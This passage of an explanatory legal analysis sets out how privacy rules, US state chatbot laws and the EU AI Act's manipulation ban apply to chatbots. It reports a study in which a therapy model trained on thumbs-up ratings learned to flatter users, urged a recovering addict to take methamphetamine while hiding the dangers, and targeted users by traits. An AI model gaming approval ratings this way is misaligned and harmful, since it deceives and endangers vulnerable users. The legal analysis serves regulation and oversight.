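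These rules can prevent some manipulation by denying a company the profile it would need. But they mainly regulate data, so a company with a valid legal basis and accurate records could still train its model on a reward that favours flattery.

### Chatbot laws in US states

American states have begun to regulate chatbots that form relationships with users. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, applies to systems that retain information from earlier sessions to personalise conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotions and sustain a dialogue about personal matters. Operators must have a procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts and must remind users at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a human.

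California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, also requires procedures for responding to users' suicidal thoughts. It requires a disclosure if a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, and reminders to take breaks for users known to be minors. People harmed by a violation can sue. Both laws target some of the most serious harms and deception about what the chatbot is, but a chatbot can comply with both and still flatter its users.

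Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots restricts the sale and sharing of what users write. It also bans suppliers from using those messages, including any worries users confide, to decide whether to show someone an ad, which product to advertise or how to present it, except when they advertise the chatbot itself. The law covers only chatbots that offer something like therapy.

California's general privacy law covers a wider range of services. Loomba and Leong note that it treats inferences used to profile a consumer as personal information. The law can therefore regulate a company's guess that Ana is anxious in the same way as her own words.

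### The EU's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act addresses manipulation directly. It has applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Its ban on manipulative systems has several conditions, all of which must be met:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Their aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision.
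- As a result, a person or group takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It doesn't require deception, but the same conditions of materially distorted behaviour and significant harm apply.

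Ana's case would probably fall outside both bans, because buying an unnecessary kettle isn't significant harm. Older EU rules on unfair commercial practices fit better. They prohibit misleading claims that lead consumers to buy things they otherwise wouldn't, whether or not the seller uses AI. They also give special protection to groups whose credulity, which Article 5 doesn't mention, makes them vulnerable in a way the seller could foresee.

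### Applying the ban to a therapy chatbot

The therapy model trained by Williams and colleagues is a stronger case. Suppose a company trains such a model on thumbs-up ratings and releases it in the EU. Like the study's model, it encourages Pedro to take methamphetamine to keep his job and leaves out the dangers. He takes the drug and relapses.

The harm is serious, and hiding the dangers impairs his ability to make an informed decision. Article 5 covers effects as well as aims, and under the Act's introductory text the company need not have intended significant harm. This weakens the company's probable defence that nobody made the model manipulative on purpose. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on Prohibited Artificial Intelligence Practices* (2025) mention systems that learn to manipulate because they can exploit human feedback in training. By contrast, a Texas law in force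 since January 2026 bans AI systems that encourage self-harm or crime only if someone develops or deploys them with that aim.

It would be much harder to prove that Pedro would otherwise have stayed off the drug, since he was already tempted. Suppose that, in two groups of 1,000 similar users, 120 relapse after using the manipulative model and 100 after using an earlier version. The manipulative model has caused about 20 relapses. But if it prevented none, the chance that it caused any one of the 120 relapses is only one in six. Because Article 5 also protects groups, a regulator could rely on the overall increase. Only the company is likely to have such figures, perhaps from an old A/B test, and only if it recorded relapses as well as ratings.

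The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities raises a different problem, because a model can target people for traits the ban doesn't list. Pedro's addiction might count as a disability, and his fear of losing his job might count as an economic situation. But the model singled him out because he depended on the chatbot, which isn't on the list. Williams and colleagues also trained a model to target people who liked red, which no law would list as a vulnerability.

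To test whether the model treats people differently according to its notes on them, a regulator would need the version Pedro used, the notes about him and ideally his conversations. Privacy protection can make this difficult, because companies may have deleted the chats or removed the information that links them to him. Someone also has to report the problem, and Pedro may not do so if he still believes that the chatbot gave him good advice.
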